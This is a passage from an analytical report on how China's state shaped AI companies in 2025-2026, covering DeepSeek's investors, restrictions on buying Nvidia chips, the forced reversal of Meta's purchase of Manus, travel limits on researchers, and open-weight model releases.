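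But the pressure has not been uniform. *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown* (Qi, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the securities regulator let Momenta, a self-driving company, list in Hong Kong through an offshore parent. MiniMax, which listed in January, also still has an offshore parent. Momenta's application may have been too far advanced to change, or regulators may care less about self-driving cars than about language models. Either way, a company planning to list cannot tell from a published rule whether it must restructure, so the safe course is to restructure before being told to.

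### Screening investors, golden shares and party members

Soon after R1 made DeepSeek famous in early 2025, the government of Zhejiang province began screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person, two people told The Information. DeepSeek did not sell any shares until long afterwards. Nobody has published the criteria or the names of any investors the province turned away.

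The screening could have been a form of control, because an official who decides whom a founder may meet also limits where he can get money. But Liang was not looking for investors at the time, and may have welcomed help keeping them away. By 2026, DeepSeek was choosing investors itself. Some who had secured a place were setting up investment vehicles to bring in others, and one Hong Kong family office received offers of DeepSeek shares through eight channels. Liang then began vetting the ultimate investors personally, according to 黄. Both he and the government had reason to want to know whose money it was, so we can't tell from the vetting who would have prevailed if they had disagreed.

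Reports on the national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek mention votes but no veto or board seat, though the stake is small enough to resemble a golden share. WireScreen identifies no golden share at any of the five start-ups. Veto and board rights normally appear in a company's charter or in private shareholder agreements, so a register would not reveal them. The documented golden shares at developers are still those at large platform companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

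Party committees are equally hard to detect from ownership records. The Wire China profiled 52 leading figures in Chinese AI in February 2025, and WireScreen counted seven Communist Party members among them, only one of whom was a company's chief executive. But founders' party membership is a poor guide to whether a company has a committee, because ordinary employees can form one.

### Did the state buy influence, or did Liang set the terms?

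The terms of the October round support the second explanation. Some investors asked for better conditions and learned that the terms were not negotiable, a person involved told 杨. They also received little information about the company. At least one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure, and DeepSeek did not change the structure for it. DeepSeek rejected another would-be investor that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. More investors wanted shares than could get them, so Liang could do without a few.

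China Mobile and Citic Securities, both state-controlled, accepted non-voting shares in DeepSeek. This would be strong evidence against party-state capitalism if the leadership had wanted votes, but there is no sign that it asked for them. The two companies also want profits and business partners, and they may have accepted the shares only because they expected a good return. The state investor that stayed out was following an internal rule, which is a much weaker demand than an order from the Politburo.

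The exception for the national AI fund suggests that some parts of the state could get better terms. Perhaps the fund had a similar rule against investing through partnerships, and DeepSeek decided that the fund's backing was worth an exception. The fund can't outvote Liang with 0.4%, but a direct shareholder in a Chinese limited company may attend its meetings and ask to inspect its accounts. The stake therefore gives one state body rights that the other investors gave up.

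State investors can also gain influence without votes. China Mobile and China Telecom run data centres and could become large customers, and many of the industrial investors hope to work with DeepSeek, according to 杨. Liang would have commercial reasons to listen to them, but he would have the same reasons to listen to Tencent. This influence therefore comes as much from being a useful partner as from being state-owned.

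The planned listing gives officials more power over DeepSeek, because regulators can delay or refuse it whoever holds the votes. They showed this with Ant, even though its investors included the well-connected Boyu Capital, which has now put 3.5 billion yuan into DeepSeek. DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities, one of its new shareholders, to prepare an offering on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. Liang reportedly wants the money partly for share awards that would keep researchers from leaving for ByteDance and Xiaomi.

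StepFun's trouble shows the risk to a start-up of relying on local officials. The company took money from Shanghai's state funds in January and gave up its offshore structure in April. On 24 November the party's anti-corruption body announced an investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's party chief and a member of the Politburo, who had championed StepFun. The investigation put state-backed technology investments in the city under scrutiny. Shortly after the announcement, StepFun and Infinigence, which supplies computing power, suspended their plans to list in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans*.

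It is not known whether anyone ordered StepFun to stop its listing. Under the fragmented authoritarianism account, a city government is a useful ally against Beijing, and Shanghai was one for most of the year. But when the central government turned against the city's leader, StepFun's connection to him became a liability, and the company had no quick way to replace the investors he had helped bring in. DeepSeek had far more state money but no comparable local patron, and it was still preparing its own listing.

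## The restrictions on buying Nvidia chips, 2025 and 2026

State investors accepted non-voting shares in DeepSeek, but officials still intervened in which chips DeepSeek and its rivals bought. From August 2025 Beijing discouraged, and later restricted, purchases of Nvidia chips. The developers' interests conflicted with the government's, and a lot of money was at stake. Developers wanted the fastest chips they could buy, along with Nvidia's software, which their engineers already knew. The government wanted them to use Chinese chips so that domestic chipmakers would have customers and the AI industry would depend less on Washington.

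The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so Beijing's decisions matter only for the chips that Washington allows. This section discusses four of them. The H20 was a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for China. The RTX Pro 6000D and the later RTX Pro 5500 are less powerful graphics cards. The H200 is much more powerful and was the best AI chip on the market until late 2024. Washington still bans sales of newer data-centre chips such as the B300.

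### The decisions and who made them

| Date | What officials reportedly did | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Asked firms to justify their orders for the H20 | CAC, with the NDRC and MIIT |
| September 2025 | Told firms to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D | CAC |
| November 2025 | Barred Nvidia chips from ByteDance's new data centres | Not named |
| January 2026 | Asked some firms to halt H200 orders | Not named; customs blocked imports |
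| July 2026 | Told firms they could buy a limited number of H200s | Not named |
| August 2026 | Let in about 10,000 H200s each for ByteDance and Tencent | Not named |
| September 2026 | Asked about plans to buy the RTX Pro 5500 and signalled approval | MIIT |
| By November 2026 | Withheld approval for large-scale H200 imports | Not named |

No agency is known to have published any of these decisions. Journalists learned of them from unnamed sources, and many of the articles repeat one another. For instance, most coverage of the July easing is based on one report in The Information that cited two people. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites a separate unnamed source for the same plan.

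In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political problems eased. It sold about $50 million worth. In May 2026 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China and that she did not know whether any imports would be allowed. That July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the number of H200s shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

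The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. China's first restriction came soon after. On 31 July the CAC publicly summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied building into it. In August officials called in Tencent, ByteDance and other buyers and asked why Chinese chips were not good enough. According to the Financial Times, officials had also taken offence when the American commerce secretary said that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

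The September order to cancel purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D may have hurt the firms less, even though it looks harsher. The Financial Times reported that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards, but Reuters had reported the day before that demand was lukewarm because buyers thought the card too expensive for its speed. Companies that already had these doubts would have lost little by cancelling their orders.

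ByteDance had more to lose in November, since it was reportedly the largest Chinese buyer of Nvidia chips that year. Earlier in November, Reuters had reported an order requiring data centres built with state money to use only Chinese chips. The restriction on ByteDance apparently went further, because it covered data centres that a private company was building for itself.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Beijing's response changed several times. In January 2026 officials asked some companies to halt their orders, and customs officers told shipping agents that the chip could not enter China. Later that month Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had received conditional approval, and that the NDRC was still settling the conditions. No H200s had arrived by May.

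The July plan required each company to state how many H200s it needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The first deliveries followed in August under import licences granted case by case. They were allowed on the condition that most of the chips Washington had licensed for each company stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

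In September the MIIT asked firms how many RTX Pro 5500s they planned to buy and what for. It told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases, according to ChinaTechNews' *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), though Reuters could not verify this. The CAC had led the 2025 restrictions, partly on security grounds, whereas the MIIT is responsible for industry. The change of agency could mean that officials had come to see chips mainly as a supply problem, but too few of the reports name an agency to be sure.

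### What the firms asked for and what they received

The figures for the H200 come from different stages of the approval process. Sellers applied to Washington for licences to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Washington approved about 879,000. These totals include chips from Nvidia's rival AMD and don't show whether Beijing permitted the purchases. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that tables from May listed the approvals as "Approved, not shipped". Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 Nvidia chips.

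Beijing planned to allow far fewer. The July total was reportedly under 200,000 for all companies together. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) put this at less than half of what the firms had requested, which implies requests for more than 400,000. For comparison, a single large data centre can hold that many of Nvidia's newer chips.

Deliveries were even smaller. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Ten thousand is about 13% of the Nvidia chips that Washington had licensed for each of Tencent and ByteDance by May.

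The figure of 600,000 may be wrong, or may count something other than completed sales. Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the three months to 25 October. At about $27,000 each, the price Reuters had reported in late 2025, that is roughly 90,000 H200s. The 600,000 chips said to be in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of them as sales, which could explain the gap.

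On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Washington had also issued new export rules on 16 November. The halt therefore can't be attributed to Beijing alone.

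### Complying, asking for exceptions and training abroad

The firms' compliance in August 2025 is the most informative, because they still had a choice. Officials had asked them to explain their H20 orders but had not, as far as we know, banned the chip outright. Yet Nvidia sold at most 2.5% of what it had thought possible. Kress blamed politics and stronger competition in China, so official pressure explains only part of the weak sales. But Reuters reported in early September that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent still wanted Nvidia's chips, so they had probably not just lost interest.

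By January 2026, the firms' compliance is weaker evidence of their willingness to obey. Customs officers can stop a shipment whether or not the buyer agrees, so a large company has no practical way to defy an import ban. The state has strong control at the border, but that does not show that managers would have followed an informal request of the same kind.

After that, the firms mostly asked for permission. They told officials how many chips they needed and, under the July procedure, had to explain why a Chinese chip was not good enough. No large developer is reported to have criticised the restrictions in public. The restrictions did not hurt all the firms equally, because Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu also design AI chips, and a policy that hurt their model developers could help their chip businesses.

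Firms also ordered heavily whenever a chip seemed likely to be allowed. Within a month of the MIIT's signal, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, worth over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). One source said Nvidia might supply only 5% to 10% of the quantities requested, or roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies. The orders probably overstate what the companies needed, since a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has reason to ask for more, but they still show that a year of official pressure had not persuaded these companies to do without Nvidia.

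Chinese developers could also use Nvidia chips by training their models abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres, where they could rent the chips from foreign owners. Earlier that year, according to the Wall Street Journal, four engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They carried the training data this way because sending it over the internet would have taken months.

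This was mainly a way around American restrictions. The Financial Times dated the increase to April 2025, when Washington blocked the H20 and Beijing had not yet objected to the chip. Chinese officials have since tolerated the practice, and in August 2026 they required most of the licensed H200s to stay outside the mainland. Beijing restricted only imports, which kept the home market for domestic chips and let the richest firms train models abroad. A ban on using Nvidia chips anywhere would have protected Chinese chipmakers more but slowed the country's best developers.

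Training abroad has limits. China's data laws restrict sending users' personal information out of the country, so companies generally have to train on it in China. Hong Kong is a poor substitute for Malaysia because it lacks the electricity to run the chips stored there, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Smaller developers may not be able to afford large foreign data centres.

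### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the authorities encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, the Financial Times reported that August, again from unnamed sources. DeepSeek tried and failed. It found the chips unstable, the links between them slow and Huawei's software worse than Nvidia's. Training requires thousands of chips to work on one calculation for weeks while constantly exchanging results, so one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up all the rest.

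Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run on Huawei's Ascend chips. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running a finished model to answer users). Inference is easier to move to different chips because a smaller group of chips can handle each request, and a failure does not ruin weeks of work. These problems reportedly delayed the new model, which DeepSeek had planned to release in May.

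The report does not make clear which agency approached DeepSeek, or whether it offered or threatened anything. Its word "encouraged" could describe a friendly suggestion or administrative guidance that the company felt unable to refuse. DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to try, because American controls threatened its supply of Nvidia chips and its founder had named the lack of chips as his main problem.

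DeepSeek then returned to Nvidia, and there is no sign that anyone punished it. By July 2026 officials had put it on the shortlist for H200s. They seem to have accepted a technical failure as an excuse, which suggests that the demand was negotiable as long as the company had made a real effort. They might have responded differently if DeepSeek had flatly refused at the start.

DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. But a senior American official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the banned B300. If so, DeepSeek preferred chips it could not legally buy to Huawei's. However, the blacklisted Zhipu has shown that training on Huawei's chips is possible.

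### Did the firms win the easing, or did officials plan it?

On one reading, the firms bargained successfully. They told officials that they were short of computing power, and officials who wanted rapid progress in AI could not easily ignore them. The Information's sources said that soaring demand for processors helped bring about the July decision. Beijing had gone from telling companies to halt their orders to asking how many chips they wanted. Fragmented authoritarianism would lead us to expect this kind of change when a demand burdens companies.

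On the other reading, officials relaxed the rules for their own reasons and meant to tighten them again later. Analysts quoted by Feng called the easing a "middle-ground solution" that would relieve the shortage of chips for training while Chinese chipmakers improved. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, thought domestic chips were unlikely to make up the shortage in the near term. If this reading is right, the government would let in enough chips to keep its best developers competitive without taking many customers from Huawei.

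The quantities suggest that officials planned the relaxation. If firms had won it by bargaining, those with the most influence or the greatest need would probably have received more. Instead, several companies received about 10,000 chips each, which looks more like a ration. Officials also held back most of the H200s after August, although demand had not fallen. No ministry is reported to have openly taken the firms' side, as the economic ministries may have done over the 2023 AI rules. The city of Beijing did subsidise computing on foreign chips, but at a lower rate than on Chinese ones.

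The two readings overlap. Officials could hardly plan a quota without learning from the companies how short of chips they were, and supplying that information gives a company some influence over the quota. Beijing may also have held up imports to show that it did not need American chips, since it was negotiating with Washington over trade throughout this period. In that case, neither the firms' complaints nor the progress of Chinese chipmakers would fully explain the timing.

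The quota would appear to be planned if minutes or drafts showed that officials had linked it to Huawei's production before the firms complained, or if it shrank as Chinese output grew, even while developers protested. Evidence that one ministry had argued for the firms against another, or that a company had got a larger allowance by threatening to move its work abroad, would suggest bargaining. The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong may offer a test. If Beijing admits them while Chinese chips are scarce but keeps them out once Huawei can meet demand, the planners' timetable probably mattered more than the firms' wishes.

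## The reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, and limits on people and capital leaving China

A software company is harder to stop at the border than a shipment of Nvidia chips, because it can send its product abroad over the internet and its engineers can take ordinary flights. In 2025 a Chinese start-up called Manus moved to Singapore without any known objection from officials, and that December Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought it for more than $2 billion. Four months later the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale, and they did. This is a conflict case, since the founders and Meta both wanted the sale and the government wanted it cancelled.

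### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Butterfly Effect makes Manus, an AI agent launched in March 2025 that carries out tasks such as market research or building an app with little supervision. The founder, Xiao Hong, set up a Beijing company in April 2022, and engineers there built the early version of the product, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis based on official documents and press reports. A Singapore company followed around 2023. Manus runs on other companies' language models, so Butterfly Effect is not strictly a developer, but state media praised it alongside DeepSeek as an example of Chinese innovation.

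In April 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, and one of its partners joined the board. Manus then moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, closed its Chinese offices in July and laid off staff in China. The move helped it avoid both American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese rules on sending intellectual property and capital abroad (Crellin 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). A person who knew the founders' thinking told Reuters reporters Wu, Chen and Baptista that the founders believed the company could not survive without the move.

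Meta completed the purchase on 29 December. By then Manus had yearly revenue of over $100 million and 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. Meta had examined the company for only a few weeks, and neither side had asked for Chinese approval of the sale or of the earlier move, according to five of Wu and colleagues' sources. Chan, Leung and Chan (2026) reported in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* that Meta had promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. The promise was presumably meant to reassure Washington, but it also meant that Beijing would lose those ties to the company.

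### The review and the order

The National Security Commission, a party body led by Xi, gave an opinion on the deal shortly after Meta announced it, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in OODA Loop's *Inside China’s probe of Meta’s conspiratorial $2bn Manus deal*. On 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions.

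In March the NDRC, the state planning agency, summoned Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules and then told them not to leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel inside the country. The Wall Street Journal called the restriction guidance rather than a formal exit ban. The distinction probably made little difference to the two men, since officials can impose a formal ban if someone tries to leave. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

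China's one-sentence decision of 27 April, reported in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), prohibits foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and orders the parties to revoke the deal. It does not name Meta or give a reason. Meta replied that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law".

*Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that by 11 June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to phase the product out. Manus's founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) described a plan by three earlier investors, Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund, to buy it back for $2 billion.

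On 11 August Manus told its users that it would operate independently again and would delete data that some of them had generated since the day of Meta's purchase. Those users could back up the data first and restore it afterwards, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

In October Manus raised more than $500 million. IDG Capital led the round with Boyu, the politically connected firm that had also invested in Ant and DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part, but the announcement did not list Benchmark. Manus has considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong listing, but it will not start that process before 2027. It also plans to hire in China again, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over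 $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026).

### How a sale in Singapore became foreign investment in China

The order is based on China's foreign investment security review, which is similar to that of CFIUS, the American committee that screens foreign purchases of US companies. The current rules took effect in January 2021. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that foreign investors must notify the authorities before investing in military fields or taking control of a business in certain other fields, including important information technology and "key technologies". Control can mean a majority of the shares or enough influence over a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

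A review has up to three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last one. They can approve the investment, approve it with conditions or prohibit it. If the investor has already bought the business, officials can order the investor to sell it and restore the situation that existed before the purchase. The Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final, so the parties cannot appeal to a court or a higher office.

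Officials have not explained publicly how an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one counts as investment in China. Chambers reconstructs the likely argument. The law covers investment made in China "directly or indirectly". Engineers in Beijing did the early work on Manus, and Xiao still owned 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. By calling Manus a "project", the order treats the product, technology and team as one continuous thing, whichever company owns them. Meta's purchase would then have given a foreign investor control of a Chinese project.

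Commentators in state media made much the same argument after the decision. In one commentary translated in Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*, a lawyer said the companies themselves should have notified the authorities because Meta would gain "actual control".

The argument is weakest on what Manus still had in China by December 2025. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) states that Manus had dissolved its original Chinese company, while a lawyer quoted by state television said that a Chinese company remained with some business. No court will settle which account is correct. If nothing remained, officials were reviewing the technology's origins more than what Meta was buying. The order also does not specify how strong a connection with China must be, so founders who move abroad cannot know in advance when their company stops being Chinese for this purpose.

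Officials used a foreign investment security review, though many lawyers had expected them to use export controls. Manus may not fit the entry in China's export catalogue that looks most relevant, which covers speech and AI interface technologies designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. The security review let officials judge the deal as a whole without having to show that any one technology needed a licence. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* says that Beijing had never publicly used this mechanism before. Officials had, however, intervened in a few foreign acquisitions under older rules.

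### Why the parties obeyed

China had power over people and companies with interests in the country, although it has no authority over Singapore's company register and could not make an American court enforce the order. Xiao and Ji were already in China. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, which had sold their shares to Meta, would need good relations with Chinese regulators long after the case was over. Companies that break the review rules also receive a bad entry in the national credit system, and several departments can then penalise them together, according to CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction*.

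Meta was also exposed to pressure from Beijing because, although China blocks its main apps, it sells advertising to Chinese companies that want customers abroad. A Brussels lawyer told Wu and colleagues that Manus's move to Singapore made enforcement harder, but that Beijing might force Meta to comply by targeting its assets in China.

Meta could not expect much help from the American government. The White House made no statement about the order, and Geopolitechs suggests this was because American officials had also disliked the deal. President Trump was also due in Beijing in mid-May to meet Xi. A company might have held out longer if the American government had wanted its purchase to go through.

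It is not known which of these pressures persuaded Meta. The founders' decision to travel to Beijing in March probably made enforcement much easier, because they lived in Singapore and could have stayed there. If they came willingly, an informal summons worked on people who were already out of the state's reach, which is stronger evidence of its influence than the instruction to stay. They may also have expected an ordinary meeting and misjudged the risk, in which case the next founders officials summon may not come.

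The reversal was also less complete than the order required, because Manus's employees had worked inside Meta for months and engineers would keep what they had learned. Meta has since released its own agent app, Muse, although there is no evidence that it uses Manus's work.

### Which agency was in charge

The commerce ministry spoke for the government in January, but an office inside the NDRC issued the decision in April. It is more likely that officials chose a different law than that one ministry took the case from the other. The commerce ministry handles export licences, and in January it was reportedly examining whether Manus had needed one. The two agencies jointly lead the foreign investment review, but its office belongs to the NDRC, so the NDRC's name would appear on the decision whichever agency had pressed for it. The NDRC was also questioning the founders about investment rules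 by March.

On 2 April the commerce ministry said it knew nothing about travel restrictions. The agencies may not have been sharing information, or the ministry could equally have been avoiding the question. Either way, the National Security Commission had given its opinion before any ministry spoke in public, so the agencies, as in Ant's case, had little reason to resist.

### Leaving freely and being brought back

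Party-state capitalism explains the reversal well. The leadership saw a threat to security, the agencies worked towards one result, and the companies reversed a finished deal within months. No city or ministry is reported to have argued for Manus. It had little to offer them after closing its offices in Beijing and Wuhan, which removed the jobs and prestige that local officials might have defended.

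The same account does not explain the start of the case well. Manus became famous in March 2025, took American investment in April and left China by the summer. If officials had been supervising AI companies closely, they would have had months to object. Perhaps nobody was responsible for stopping a small company from moving, the kind of gap we would expect under fragmented authoritarianism. Or perhaps officials did not mind the move and objected only to the American buyer.

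State-linked media gave different answers to this question. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, says the decision does not restrict AI companies from going abroad. But the Global Times, a party newspaper, wrote that the biggest problem was Manus abruptly cutting its ties with China after taking American investment. Both pieces appeared after the order, so neither is good evidence of what officials thought in the summer of 2025.

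Fragmented authoritarianism also predicts bargaining, and the review rules allow it. A buyer can change its plan or accept conditions, such as keeping some of the research in China. Chambers thinks a flat prohibition usually follows failed talks, although the order does not state whether any took place. Any compromise that Manus or Meta offered had no visible effect on the outcome.

The financial cost of the reversal is hard to judge. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that the new round would value Manus at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid. If the earlier investors did buy it back for $2 billion, they have since doubled their money on paper. But the company's yearly revenue had reportedly grown from $100 million to $500 million by June, so Meta paid about 20 times revenue and the October investors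 about 8 times. At Meta's multiple, the company would have been worth $10 billion.

Part of that gap may reflect the loss of American buyers, who can pay more than anyone else. Competition from free AI agents and the normal fall in such multiples as a company grows would also have lowered the price. We therefore cannot say how much Beijing's decision reduced it, and no valuation measures the founders' loss of the right to leave the country.

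The United States has forced a similar reversal. In August 2020 CFIUS ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business, nearly three years after ByteDance bought the company that business grew from. Congress later passed a law to force a sale, and the Supreme Court upheld it in a published judgment in January 2025. ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20% in the new American venture. Both governments acted across borders to stop a foreign owner from controlling technology they cared about. But ByteDance could read the government's reasons, challenge them in court and keep part of the business, whereas Meta and Manus received a one-sentence decision that they had no right to appeal.

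The Manus case is strong evidence that the state can decide who owns an AI company once China's leaders take an interest. It is weaker evidence about large developers, which employ far more people and have more allies in government. The state was also demanding that companies stop something, as it did in the crackdown on the platforms.

### American money and researchers' passports

In late April 2026, around the time of the Manus order, the NDRC and several other agencies told leading AI firms, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, to refuse American capital in new funding rounds unless they had clearance, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg. Quartz and The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* relayed the report. The instruction resembles administrative guidance more than law.

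The rule probably hurt the firms less than it seems, though they would presumably have liked to choose their own investors. Since January 2025 an American rule has restricted US investment in some Chinese AI companies, so part of this money was already unavailable. Chinese investors were also eager to invest, as DeepSeek's October round shows. The loss would be greatest for a start-up that already had American shareholders and wanted more money from them.

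Limits on travel began earlier. In March 2025 three people told The Information that company executives had restricted foreign travel by some research staff. Employees reportedly handed in their passports. At about the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that Washington might detain them as bargaining chips.

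It is unclear whether DeepSeek or the government decided to collect the passports. The company had its own reason, because American firms were offering leading researchers enormous salaries. But an employer in California could not have collected its employees' passports, and DeepSeek may have acted on a request from officials or guessed what they wanted.

By May 2026, Bloomberg had reported that people doing advanced AI work at Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval from the authorities before going abroad. According to Information Age, officials had put people on a list based on how important their work was to the country, not just their seniority. The Next Web describes a wider group of private companies asking researchers for their passports, sometimes under company policy and sometimes under government guidance. The stated reason was that the researchers' work might give them access to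 state or commercial secrets.

State bodies in China have long held the passports of senior staff, but the practice is much less common for engineers at private companies. It could make the companies miss foreign conferences and lose partnerships and perhaps recruits, although no large developer is reported to have objected. The restrictions get harder to enforce as the list grows from a few dozen people to thousands.

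Some of this practice now has a firmer legal basis. Under border rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, officials can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) adds that citizens who commit crimes against national security while abroad can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. The new rules mention technology explicitly, unlike the vaguer exit law of 2012, so founders who move a product abroad have clearer notice of the risk. But the rules do not account for requiring researchers who have broken no rule to get permission to attend a conference.

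### How founders have responded

The investigation frightened other Chinese start-ups and their investors even before the order, according to Wu and colleagues' sources. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* reports that Duncan Clark, a consultant who once advised Alibaba, predicted founders would conclude that "if you start in China, you stay in China". By late May, Moonshot and several other companies were considering moving their place of incorporation back to the mainland, though regulators' pressure on offshore companies that want to list gave them another reason to do so.

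Founders could instead leave China before they have built anything. The security review depends on finding Chinese technology, staff or data in a company's past, and a founder who starts development in Singapore leaves much less to find. A lawyer quoted by Wu and colleagues expects investors to demand that companies make a real separation from China by moving their research and intellectual property as well as their headquarters.

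There is little evidence yet that founders are leaving China earlier. They would be hard to count, because a company that never existed in China appears in no Chinese register. Researchers at the big laboratories, who are among the most likely to start the next companies, may also need permission to travel. If more Chinese founders set up abroad before launching a product, that would suggest that Beijing had lost some later startups by keeping Manus.

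## Open-weight releases and the export controls proposed in October 2026

Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their strongest models. China's government could make Meta give up Manus, but no government can recall a model after people abroad have downloaded it. In mid-2026 officials began discussing limits on publishing weights with the developers, and on 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that would cover the largest models.

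Whether such controls create a conflict case depends on who wanted the models published. A common American view is that the state did. The subtitle of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), for example, refers to "China's Open AI Strategy". If so, a company that stopped publishing would only be following a new instruction. If the companies had their own reasons for publishing, a ban would make them give up something they valued.

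### Why companies published their models

In May 2023, before DeepSeek had released anything, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that the company would share most of its results. He wanted small firms to be able to use large models cheaply, and he did not want a few companies to control the technology. In a second interview, in July 2024, still before the company was famous, he argued that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned. He said the company lost little by publishing and earned respect that helped attract researchers.

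As a founder, Liang had reason to make a business decision sound generous. But he said these things before China's leaders had shown any public interest in him, so he was probably not repeating their wishes. DeepSeek also had no need to sell access to its models, because High-Flyer was paying for its research.

Alibaba had a commercial motive for giving Qwen models away, because customers who build products on them may well run those products on servers rented from Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud announced in May 2024 that more than 90,000 businesses had adopted Qwen in its first year. For smaller developers, a free model is cheap advertising. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reports that many Chinese developers have kept their models open to gain users. It also cites a Brookings commentary that links the developers' interest in large user bases to chip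 restrictions and scarce financing.

Open weights also help Chinese developers attract foreign customers who distrust Chinese software. A bank in Frankfurt may refuse to send its documents to a server in Hangzhou, but it can run a downloaded model on its own machines, where the developer never sees the data. Running a model locally does not remove the censorship trained into some models, but most business customers have little reason to ask about censored subjects such as the Tiananmen crackdown.

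### The companies that stayed closed

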